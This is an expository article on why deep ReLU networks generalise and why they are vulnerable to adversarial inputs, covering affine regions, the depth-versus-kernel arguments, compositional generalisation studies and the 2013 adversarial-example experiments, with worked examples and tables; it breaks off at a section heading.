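# Why deep networks generalise beyond their training data, and why this makes them vulnerable to adversarial inputs

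## What a deep network computes and what counts as new data

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that fits many-layered functions, called deep neural networks, to examples. A network for recognising photographs takes in the brightness values of an image and outputs a score for each category. Its designers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure then sets the numbers inside it, often many millions of them, so that the scores are correct on a finite collection of labelled pictures. Deep learning became the dominant approach in computer vision after 2012, when a network named AlexNet won the ImageNet photograph-classification contest by a wide margin.

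Such networks are usually right about new photographs of the kind they were trained on, which is called generalisation. Yet a change to one of those photographs that no person would notice can make the same network wrong, often with high confidence. An input deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Explaining both facts requires knowing what sort of function a network is and what "new" means, because the word covers at least four different situations.

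### Layers, and a network small enough to do by hand

The building block is the neuron. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function. A layer is a row of neurons with the same inputs, so it amounts to a matrix $W$ of weights, a vector $b$ of biases, and $\sigma$ applied entry by entry. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, write a network with $L$ such hidden layers as

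$$x^{(0)} = x,\qquad x^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell-1)}x^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell-1)}\big)\ \text{ for } \ell = 1,\dots,L,\qquad \Phi(x) = W^{(L)}x^{(L)} + b^{(L)}.$$

The entries of $x^{(\ell)}$ are the activations of layer $\ell$, and the whole list is that layer's representation of the input. Used loosely, "weights" means all the adjustable numbers, including biases.

Without $\sigma$, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because composing affine maps (linear maps plus a constant) gives another affine map. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, is the usual choice of $\sigma$ in theoretical work and a very common one in practice. Smooth variants such as the SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, round off its corner.

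Here is a complete ReLU network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

Both hidden neurons have weight 1, their biases are 0 and −1, and the output layer multiplies their activations by 1 and −2.

| $x$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

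The representation of the input 1.5 is the pair (1.5, 0.5). Below 0 both neurons output zero, so $f(x) = 0$. Between 0 and 1 only the neuron with bias 0 is active, so $f(x) = x$. Above 1 both are active, so $f(x) = x - 2(x-1) = 2 - x$. The graph from 0 to 2 is therefore two straight pieces that form a tent with its peak at 1. The line crosses zero at 2 and continues downward by the same formula, so $f(10) = -8$.

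### Affine regions

The same thing happens in a ReLU network of any size. Pick an input $x$ and note which neurons are active. For every other input with the same pattern, each ReLU acts either as the identity or as zero, and the layers multiply out into one affine map. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, carry this out explicitly. With $D^{(\ell)}$ a diagonal matrix holding a 1 for each active neuron of layer $\ell$ and a 0 for each inactive one, a network with two hidden layers becomes

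$$\Phi(z) = W^{(2)}D^{(2)}\Big(W^{(1)}D^{(1)}\big(W^{(0)}z + b^{(0)}\big) + b^{(1)}\Big) + b^{(2)} = Vz + a.$$

Each hidden neuron's weighted sum must keep its sign, which puts one linear inequality on $z$. The inputs that share an activation pattern therefore fill an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex region with flat walls that may extend to infinity. In the hand-worked network, both neurons are active at $x = 1.5$, so $V = 1 - 2 = -1$ and $a = (-2)(-1) = 2$, which again gives the line $2 - x$. The derivation also covers convolutional layers, which reuse the same few weights at every position of an image, and skip connections, because both are linear maps between the nonlinearities.

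An affine region is a part of input space on which the network is one linear map plus a constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Their example network has two inputs and six hidden neurons and computes $\max(-y, \min(0, -x))$. It has seven regions if one counts patterns of active neurons and four or five under other definitions, although only three different affine expressions ($0$, $-x$ and $-y$) occur in it. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can count the regions exactly, even with a single hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of regions may grow exponentially with depth.

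Around an input in the interior of a region, a ReLU network is exactly affine out to the nearest boundary. For questions about small changes to the input, this matters much more than the exact number of regions. Smooth activation functions blur the boundaries, so the network is then only approximately affine.

### Scores, confidence and training

A classifier has one output per class. These raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ are the logits, and the softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

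$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, and logits of 4 and 0 give 0.98. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The $p_k$ sum to one for every input, even television static, so the classifier cannot assign probability to "none of these" unless its designers add that class.

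Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$ for input $x$. The loss is 0.13 if this probability is 0.88, and 2.12 if it is 0.12. The average loss over the training examples is the empirical risk. Gradient descent lowers it by repeatedly computing its derivative with respect to every weight and moving each weight a little against its derivative. Backpropagation computes these derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule from the last layer to the first. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples.

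The tent function illustrates one such step. Suppose the last weight, $v$, starts at −1 instead of −2, and the only training example is the input 1.5 with target 0.5. The network outputs $1.5 + 0.5v = 1$, so the squared error is 0.25. The derivative of the error with respect to $v$ is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. A step of size 1 moves $v$ to −1.5, which changes the output to 0.75 and reduces the error to 0.0625. The next step moves $v$ to −1.75, and further steps bring it closer to −2.

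If the example is instead at $x = 0.5$, the neuron with bias −1 is inactive, so the derivative with respect to $v$ is zero and $v$ does not change. If all the training data lay between 0 and 1, any $v$ would fit them equally well, and the output at 1.5 would depend on the initial value of $v$.

Where training examples exist, adding more mainly improves the placement of the corners. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted $x^2$ using networks with one input and one hidden layer of twelve neurons. Each hidden neuron in such a network adds at most one corner, so twelve was the maximum. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. This is a one-dimensional toy problem, and photographs vary in far more directions in which examples can leave gaps.

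### Four senses of "beyond the training data"

The standard theory of learning assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (the i.i.d. assumption). A network's risk is its expected loss on a fresh draw from $\mathcal{D}$, and the network generalises well if its risk is low. A low empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples, doesn't guarantee this, since a network could in principle memorise those examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls the i.i.d. assumption strong but says that little can be done without it, because data from one distribution may have no bearing on another.

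"New" can then mean any of the following.

- A fresh draw from the same distribution: another roll of the same die.
- A point outside the convex hull of the training inputs, the hull being the set of all their weighted averages: a spot outside a rubber band stretched round pins on a board.
- A point outside the range of the training inputs, or from a different distribution: a growth chart for children consulted about a man of forty.
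- A point off the data manifold: a fly hovering just above a sheet of paper when all the ink is on the sheet.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nearly every way of filling in that list gives static. Researchers usually assume that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Its number of dimensions is the number of variables, such as pose, lighting and shape, needed to describe the images. This is still an assumption, and even for handwritten digits Hein and colleagues write only of what follows "if it is really a low-dimensional manifold".

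Data can also come from a different distribution without containing unusual numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) repeats a well-known case in which a classifier fails on cows on a beach because it relies on the grass behind the cows in its training pictures. Every pixel value in the beach photograph is ordinary, but the combination is new. The same paper distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes, from concept shift, where the label for a given input changes.

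A point can easily be new in one of these senses and not in another. If a hundred training points are drawn at random from a circle, one more point drawn the same way is i.i.d., on the manifold, and most likely within the range of both coordinates. But it is outside the convex hull of the training points, because a circle curves outside every chord between two of its points. The centre of the circle is almost certainly inside the hull, but it is a full radius off the manifold. Similarly, the average of two photographs is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure and is off the manifold of ordinary photographs.

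Whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor measure of how familiar it is to a network. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) sets out the usual expectation that a model interpolates inside the hull and has to extrapolate outside it. But *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reports that test images almost never fall inside the hull, and that networks classify them well anyway. Claims that networks "only interpolate" or "must extrapolate" therefore mean little without a definition of the term and of the space it applies to, such as raw pixels or a hidden layer's representation.

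### A tiny step away

Adversarial examples need a measure of how much an input has changed. Let $\delta = x' - x$ be the change, with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$. Two measures dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A bound on the max norm limits how much each pixel value can change but lets all of them change at once, while a bound on the L2 norm limits the total length of the change. For a change $\delta$ to an image with $d$ pixel values, the two norms are related by $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, so they can differ greatly when $d$ is large. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $d = 150{,}528$, shifting every value by 0.01 gives a max norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9. An L2 bound of 1 allows a change of about 0.0026 to every value, or a change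 from 0 to 1 in a single value. A perturbation size $\varepsilon$ therefore has to be stated together with its norm.

Petersen and Zech give a definition that works with any norm. Let $h$ be the trained classifier for two classes, +1 and −1, and let $g$ be the ground truth, meaning the label a person would give, with the value 0 for inputs that show neither class. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$ with perturbation size $\varepsilon$ if

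1. $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$,
2. $g(x) = g(x') \neq 0$,
3. $h(x) = g(x)$ but $h(x') \neq g(x')$.

The condition on $g$ rules out changes that turn a panda into something else, and the last condition rules out pictures that the network already misclassified. Nobody has a formula for $g$, so experimenters usually pick $\varepsilon$ small enough that they can assume the true label is unchanged.

The tent function is not much help here, because its slope is never steeper than 1, so a step of 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. A classifier with only two inputs can be vulnerable, as this variant of an example by Petersen and Zech shows. Let all data lie on the horizontal axis, $x_2 = 0$, and let the true label be the sign of $x_1$ everywhere in the plane. The classifier $h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ is right on every fresh draw. At the point (0.5, 0), however, lowering $x_2$ by 0.06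 changes the score from 0.5 to −0.1 and flips the answer, although the nearest point with a different true label is 0.5 away. The risk is still zero, because it averages over draws from $\mathcal{D}$, which never produces a point off the axis. The same holds for a panda photograph with faint noise added, which is strictly no longer a photograph, though a person would still call it a panda.

Since researchers first reported adversarial images in 2013, they have repeatedly found that the same trained network can classify new photographs correctly and misclassify very slightly altered copies of them. The example in the plane shows that these two facts are compatible, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent on real photographs should arrive at anything like the coefficient 10, when 0 would have fitted the data just as well.

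## 2005–2014: why stacked layers were expected to generalise far from the examples

In the early 2000s, much of machine learning research concerned kernel machines, the best known being the support vector machine (SVM). These methods classify a new input by its resemblance to stored training examples. The case for deep networks grew largely out of a criticism of kernel machines that Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues in Montreal began to set out in 2005. At the time, researchers seldom managed to train networks with more than two or three layers.

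### Answering by resemblance

A kernel machine with the popular Gaussian kernel computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i), \qquad K(x,x_i) = e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The $x_i$ are the training inputs, and training adjusts only $b$ and the coefficients $\alpha_i$. With two classes, the answer is the sign of $f(x)$. The kernel $K$ equals 1 when $x = x_i$, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and about 0.0001 at $3\sigma$, so each example mainly affects the answers for inputs near it. Far from all the examples, every kernel term approaches zero. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) shows that the classifier then either gives one constant answer or, in nearly all cases, copies the label of the nearest training example.

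Such a method relies on a smoothness prior, a built-in preference for functions that give similar outputs to similar inputs. This is sensible when every new input has an example near it, but that is rarely true when inputs have many dimensions. If data are spread evenly over a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them needs sides of length 0.955, which is almost the whole range of every coordinate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if the data lie near a manifold, the relevant dimension is the manifold's, not the number of coordinates. But they mainly argue that dimension matters less than how often the target function changes.

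They make this exact with a 2002 theorem by Michael Schmitt. On a line, a constant plus $k$ Gaussians of equal width crosses zero at most $2k$ times. Along any straight line through input space, a Gaussian kernel machine is a sum of this form. So if some line crosses the true class boundary $m$ times, the machine needs at least $m/2$ Gaussians, and at least that many training examples. In their example, a line crosses a wavy boundary 19 times, so the machine needs at least 10 Gaussians, although a sine formula with a few parameters would describe the boundary. They add that if most of the data lie well away from the boundary, a straight line that ignores the waves may be good enough, and that takes only two Gaussians.

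Parity is a harder case. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the answer is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every input's closest neighbours have the opposite label. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux prove in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that Gaussians of equal width centred on such strings can compute parity only if there are at least $2^{d-1}$ of them. For 20 bits that is 524,288, half of all possible inputs. In the longer report, they trained an SVM on 4,000 of the 32,768 strings of 15 bits and tested it on 20,000 others. It got 90% of them wrong, much worse than chance. The SVM behaved much like a nearest-neighbour rule, and for slightly under 90% of the test strings the nearest training string was one bit away and so had the opposite label.

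Parity is an artificial problem, and it is stronger evidence against stored templates than against shallow networks, because $d+1$ Gaussians are enough if their centres may lie anywhere. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) therefore treats locality and shallowness as separate faults, and gives examples closer to vision. As a letter W slides sideways across an image, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. A U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with a copy of itself a few pixels to the left, so the stored picture nearest to a shifted U may well be an O.

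### Features that combine

The first part of the proposed remedy was the distributed representation. A network describes an input by $n$ separate features, each present or absent, instead of matching it against whole templates. Ten features can distinguish up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and thirty can distinguish more than a billion. A network that had learned "red" from red things of other shapes and "square" from squares of other colours could recognise a red square without having seen one. The number of examples needed would grow with the number of features, but the number of situations covered would grow exponentially.

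Bengio and LeCun calculate how much computation local detectors save in recognising a pattern made of two 25-pixel motifs that can appear independently anywhere in a large white image. If the image has a million pixels and each motif has 1,000 possible positions, a template machine needs a template for every pair of positions. That makes a million templates of a million pixels each, or $10^{12}$ elementary operations. Two sets of local detectors, one for each motif, need $2 \times 25 \times 1{,}000 = 50{,}000$ operations. One hidden layer is enough for this, so the saving comes from the features rather than from depth.

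A single layer of $n$ ReLU neurons cannot produce all $2^n$ patterns of activity when it has more neurons than inputs. Each neuron is active on one side of a hyperplane, and $n$ hyperplanes cut a space of $n_0$ dimensions into at most $\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n}{j}$ regions. Ten neurons with two inputs therefore produce at most $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ patterns, far fewer than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Extra layers can exceed this limit by reusing the same neurons.

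### Ten tents from twenty neurons

The standard example is the tent map

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{relu}\big(x-\tfrac12\big), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

This is the tent function of the previous section at half the width. It rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. $T(T(x))$ has two complete tents, because $T(x)$ covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 as $x$ moves from 0 to 1/2, then covers it again in reverse as $x$ moves from 1/2 to 1. Each further composition doubles the number of straight pieces but adds only two neurons, because the weighted sum that finishes one tent merges with the weighted sums that begin the next.

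| Compositions | Neurons | Straight pieces | Steepness of each piece | Fewest neurons in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 |

The last column follows because, with one input, each neuron in a single hidden layer adds at most one corner. The 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 corners, so a single layer needs at least 1,023 neurons.

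The tents also show what it would mean to generalise far from the training examples. Suppose we keep the ten tents fixed and train one more layer on top of them. The tenth tent outputs each value strictly between 0 and 1 at 1,024 different inputs, so a training example at $x = 0.0003$ also determines the network's answer at 1,023 other points, most of them far away. If the target repeats in the same way, a few examples from a small part of the interval are enough to learn the rest, but otherwise the network repeats the same mistake in about a thousand places. Bengio and LeCun claim more generally that when the pieces of a complicated function are related to one another, a non-local method can get pieces right that contain no examples.

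### Counting regions

With more inputs, the corresponding quantity is the number of affine regions. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, showed that deep ReLU networks can have many more of them than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, in the limit of very large networks. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the bound and explained it as folding. A layer that computes $(|x_1|, |x_2|)$ lays the four quadrants of the plane on top of each other, and whatever the later layers draw then appears in all four, like a cut in folded paper. In their construction each layer divides its neurons among the input coordinates and folds every coordinate into a zigzag. With $n_0$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, all at least $n_0$,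 the largest possible number of regions is at least

$$(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_{L-1})^{n_0}\; R(n_L).$$

Here $p_i$ is $n_i/n_0$ rounded down, and $R(n_L)$ is the largest number of regions that $n_L$ hyperplanes can cut an $n_0$-dimensional space into. For ten neurons and two inputs, $R$ is 56, as before.

In a network with two inputs and five layers of ten neurons, each of the first four layers multiplies the number of regions by $5^2 = 25$ and the last contributes a factor of 56, which gives 21,875,000 regions. The 2013 bound gives 35,000 for the same network. A single layer of 50 neurons produces at most 1,276. Comparing networks with the same number of weights is fairer. The deep network has 481 weights, counting biases and one output, and a shallow network with 481 weights has 120 neurons and at most 7,261 regions.

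All of these counts are maxima, and reaching them requires choosing the weights by hand. Montúfar and colleagues point out that the regions persist under small changes to the weights, so their construction does not depend on one exact setting, but they concede that the probability of finding such weights at random may be very small. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes later work by Hanin and Rolnick that put an upper bound on the average number of regions over random weights.

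Counting pieces also doesn't rule out that a much simpler function might come close enough, as in the example of the wavy boundary. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, ruled this out for repeated tents. In the version that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents, the target is the tent map composed $L^2 + 2$ times, which takes a number of layers and neurons proportional to $L^2$. For large $L$, no ReLU network with at most $L$ layers and $2^L$ neurons gets near it, even on average over the interval. The shallower network has too few pieces, so its long straight stretches each run past many peaks and valleys and must miss at least a fixed share of their area.

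The theorem holds when a network's size is measured by its number of neurons, but the choice of measure matters. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, had already noted that composing $k$ tents gives a slope of exactly $2^k$, and that the advantage of depth can disappear in an analysis of learning based on steepness. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) makes this precise with a measure of complexity based on the size of the weights. By that measure, the complexity of the sawtooth grows exponentially with the number of compositions at any network depth, and depth brings little or no benefit.

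### What training finds

A network that can express a function may still never learn it. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about Telgarsky's theorem and adds that the proof does not show that practical tasks have such a structure. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged the learning problem. Until shortly before they wrote, deep networks other than convolutional ones had generally done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. They hoped to overcome this with a recent method of Geoffrey Hinton's, which trained the layers one at a time, without labels, before ordinary gradient descent.

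Their evidence came from image recognition. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits scaled and centred to a standard format, a Gaussian SVM made 1.4% errors and convolutional networks 0.6 to 0.8%. Matching against templates works well there because the digits vary little in position. The NORB images are harder. They show toys from five categories at varying angles and positions against cluttered backgrounds, and the test toys differ from the training toys. Here the SVM made 43.3% errors and a six-layer convolutional network 7.2%. Replacing the last layer of that network with a Gaussian SVM, which then compared learned features instead of pixels, reduced the error to 5.9%. Comparing inputs with stored examples evidently works well enough when the representation is good. It is harder to tell how much depth contributed, because convolutional networks are also designed to reuse weights across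 positions.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested the promise of distributed representations more directly in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, to name two attributes of an object, such as its colour and shape. With $n$ values for each attribute, there are $n^2$ combinations. They trained the network on $k$ combinations for each value and tested it on the rest, so it had seen every colour and every shape but none of the pairs it was tested on.

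With three values per attribute, each seen in two combinations during training, accuracy was close to 100% on those combinations and much lower on the others. Digit recognition fell by around 78% on unseen pairs of digit and colour, though in every dataset accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17%. With four times as many images of the same combinations, the drops were still 60 to 80%. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each value in that test appeared in only one combination. Every digit, for instance, always had the same colour, so the network could not learn from the images whether shape or colour defined a 3, and more images of the same kind were unlikely to help.

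Showing more combinations did help. While training covered less than about a tenth of them, accuracy on the unseen ones stayed near chance. Between a quarter and three quarters it reached 60 to 80%, and beyond three quarters it passed 90% on most of the datasets. Only at this last stage did the representations become nearly additive, meaning that the activations for a red square were roughly a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. Uselis and colleagues prove that additive representations would need very little data. The reason is simple arithmetic on the vectors:

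$$\text{red square} = \text{red circle} + \text{blue square} - \text{blue circle}.$$

Chaining such steps can reach every combination from examples of just two combinations per value, provided the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 pairs are enough.

The networks trained from scratch thus became additive only after seeing most of the grid, when few combinations were left to predict. Bengio and his colleagues had criticised kernel machines for a similar need for examples nearly everywhere. Large pretrained models did better but did not solve the problem. CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, exceeded 90% on some attributes when the experimenters assumed additivity and supplied two combinations per value, but neither did so on every attribute. The conditions were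 also favourable, since each picture contained one object, only two attributes were considered at a time, and the experimenters used test data to choose the best version of each network. Ordinary photographs have far more attributes, and even in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images from the web, most adjective-noun pairings are rare or absent.

### The premise about nearby inputs

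*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the argument for depth as the view that a stack of nonlinear layers encodes a "non-local generalization prior". Such a prior lets a network assign a substantial probability to a class in parts of input space that contain no training examples. In the paper's example, an image of an object from a new viewpoint is far from the earlier images pixel by pixel, but shares their label and statistical structure.

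Szegedy and colleagues also stated an assumption that others had left implicit. The argument about distant inputs assumes that, within some small radius $\varepsilon$ of a training image, the network still gives the correct class a high probability. For a Gaussian kernel machine there is some basis for this. The Gaussian is nowhere steeper than about $0.86/\sigma$, so a step of length $\varepsilon$ changes $f$ by at most $0.86\,(\varepsilon/\sigma)\sum_i|\alpha_i|$, which is small if $\sigma$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$ and the coefficients are moderate. The argument for depth provides no such limit. In the ten-tent network, a step of 1/1,024 of the interval can change the output from 0 to 1. The same 2013 paper reported that the assumption also fails for networks trained on photographs, although nobody had had reason to think they resembled that extreme construction.

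## 2013: imperceptible changes that alter the answer

Szegedy and colleagues were trying to interpret deep networks. A common method was to collect the images that most strongly activate a single neuron and look for what they have in common. Images that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons looked just as coherent, so the group concluded that meaning lies in a layer's representation as a whole. But they judged coherence by eye, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that people are very good at finding a common theme in random collections.

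The group also looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, the group expected changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead the changes were almost invisible.

Security researchers were already studying the same problem. In 2004 they showed that a spammer could get past a linear spam filter by changing a few well-chosen words. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, extended such attacks to nonlinear SVMs and neural networks by following the gradient of the classifier's score. The attacks made a linear SVM classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, and got malicious PDF files past detectors by adding keywords to them. An attacker who could not inspect the detector could train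 a substitute on 100 files and use it to design the attack, with only slightly less success. Biggio's group sought a confident error within a fixed limit on changes, whereas Szegedy's group sought the smallest change that caused an error.

### The search

Let $x$ be an image with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f(x)$ the network's label for it, and $l$ some other label that the experimenter chooses. The task is to find the change $r$ that solves

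$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r) = l \quad\text{and}\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

The last condition is the box constraint. It keeps every pixel between black and white, so that the result is still an image. The condition on the label is harder to handle, because a label changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for the label $l$:

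$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the pixel values change. Backpropagation computes the derivatives with respect to the pixels. The optimiser was a version of L-BFGS that keeps the variables within bounds. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the function's curvature as well as its slope.

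The constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change $r$ is penalised. Take the two-input classifier $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 10x_2)$ from the first section, with the score as the logit of +1, zero as the logit of −1, and no box constraint. The starting point (0.5, 0) has the label +1, and the target is −1. If $c$ is above 6.26, any change adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so $r$ stays at zero. Between 6.26 and 5.02, the point moves towards the boundary but stops short of it. Just below 5.02, it crosses after moving 0.050, the shortest distance that works. With $c = 1$ it also crosses, but it moves 0.27, more than five times as far as necessary.

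The search is therefore for the largest $c$ that still produces the chosen label. (The 2013 paper specifies the minimum, apparently by mistake.) Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, multiplied the loss by the constant instead, so they looked for the smallest value that worked. They doubled it until the label changed, then repeatedly halved the interval between a value that failed and one that succeeded.

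When the loss is convex, as in this example, the method finds the shortest change. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the optimiser may find a longer change than necessary, and the distances it finds are upper bounds on the minimum.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured each change by its distortion, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2/n}$, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.006508, or about 1.7 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The network labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich, and they said they had picked the examples strictly at random. The search succeeded on every network for every sample they tried.

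They measured this in more detail on the MNIST digits, using six classifiers. Three were linear, with no hidden layer, and differed in the strength $\lambda$ of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Another two had two hidden layers with a sigmoid activation function, which is smooth and S-shaped. The sixth was a linear classifier that took the hidden layer of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, as its own input. The last column gives the average distortion that reduced accuracy on the training digits to 0%.

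| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 neurons | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

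The two sigmoid networks made far fewer errors on new digits than the linear classifiers, but they were about as easy to fool as the linear classifier with the weakest decay. So vulnerability doesn't require depth or steep folds like those of the ten-tent network. Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier, but that classifier got a fifth of new digits wrong.

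"Imperceptible" describes the changes to the photographs better than the changes to the digits. The distortion of 0.06 for the digits is about 15 brightness steps, nine times the AlexNet figure. Tabacof and Valle also found that the changes to digits were larger and more visible.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial distortion. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion, made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The difference is due to direction. With 784 pixel values, an adversarial distortion of 0.06 moves the image a distance of $0.06 \times \sqrt{784} \approx 1.7$, all in a direction chosen for its effect. The noise moves the image about 28, but typically only about 1 along any one direction.

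### The same change, another network

Digits altered to fool one network can also fool others, even though the search uses the weights of only one. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by giving each classifier the digits they had altered for the others. The 100-neuron network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered for the 200-neuron network, but made no errors on the originals, with or without Gaussian noise of 0.1. The 200-neuron network misclassified 6.6% of the digits altered for the 100-neuron network. Digits altered for the linear classifier with $\lambda = 1$ caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in the two networks, but these digits had a much larger distortion of 0.14.

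The error rates on altered digits mean little without the error rates on unaltered ones. For instance, the linear classifier with $\lambda = 1$ misclassified 21.1% of the digits altered to fool the 100-neuron network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered digits.

A second experiment tested whether the particular training examples were responsible. The group split the 60,000 training digits in half, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and then altered test digits. They also enlarged the same alterations to a distortion of 0.1 and tested those.

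| Test digits | First half, 100 and 100 neurons | First half, 123 and 456 neurons | Second half, 100 and 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered for the first network (0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered for the third network (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| The same, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

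Alterations made for a network trained on one set of 30,000 digits also caused errors in networks trained on 30,000 other digits. When enlarged, these alterations caused error rates of 22% to 50%, compared with less than 3% for noise of the same size. If the blind spots were accidents of the training digits, the other networks would have had theirs elsewhere, and the alterations would have done no more harm than noise. The networks had not overfitted in the ordinary sense either, since they got about 98% of new digits right.

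The training sample still matters, because enlarged alterations made for one of the two networks that shared a training half worked on the other at least 96% of the time. Alterations that also worked across the two halves must depend on something all three networks had in common. This could be the distribution of the digits or the type of network, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The group also kept a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples in the training set of a 100-neuron network, and the network's test error fell below 1.2%. Weight decay alone gave 1.6%, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, gave about 1.3%. They saw an improvement only when they altered each layer's outputs and used them to train the layers above. These errors were measured on unaltered digits, so they don't show whether the network had become harder to fool.

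### How far a change can grow

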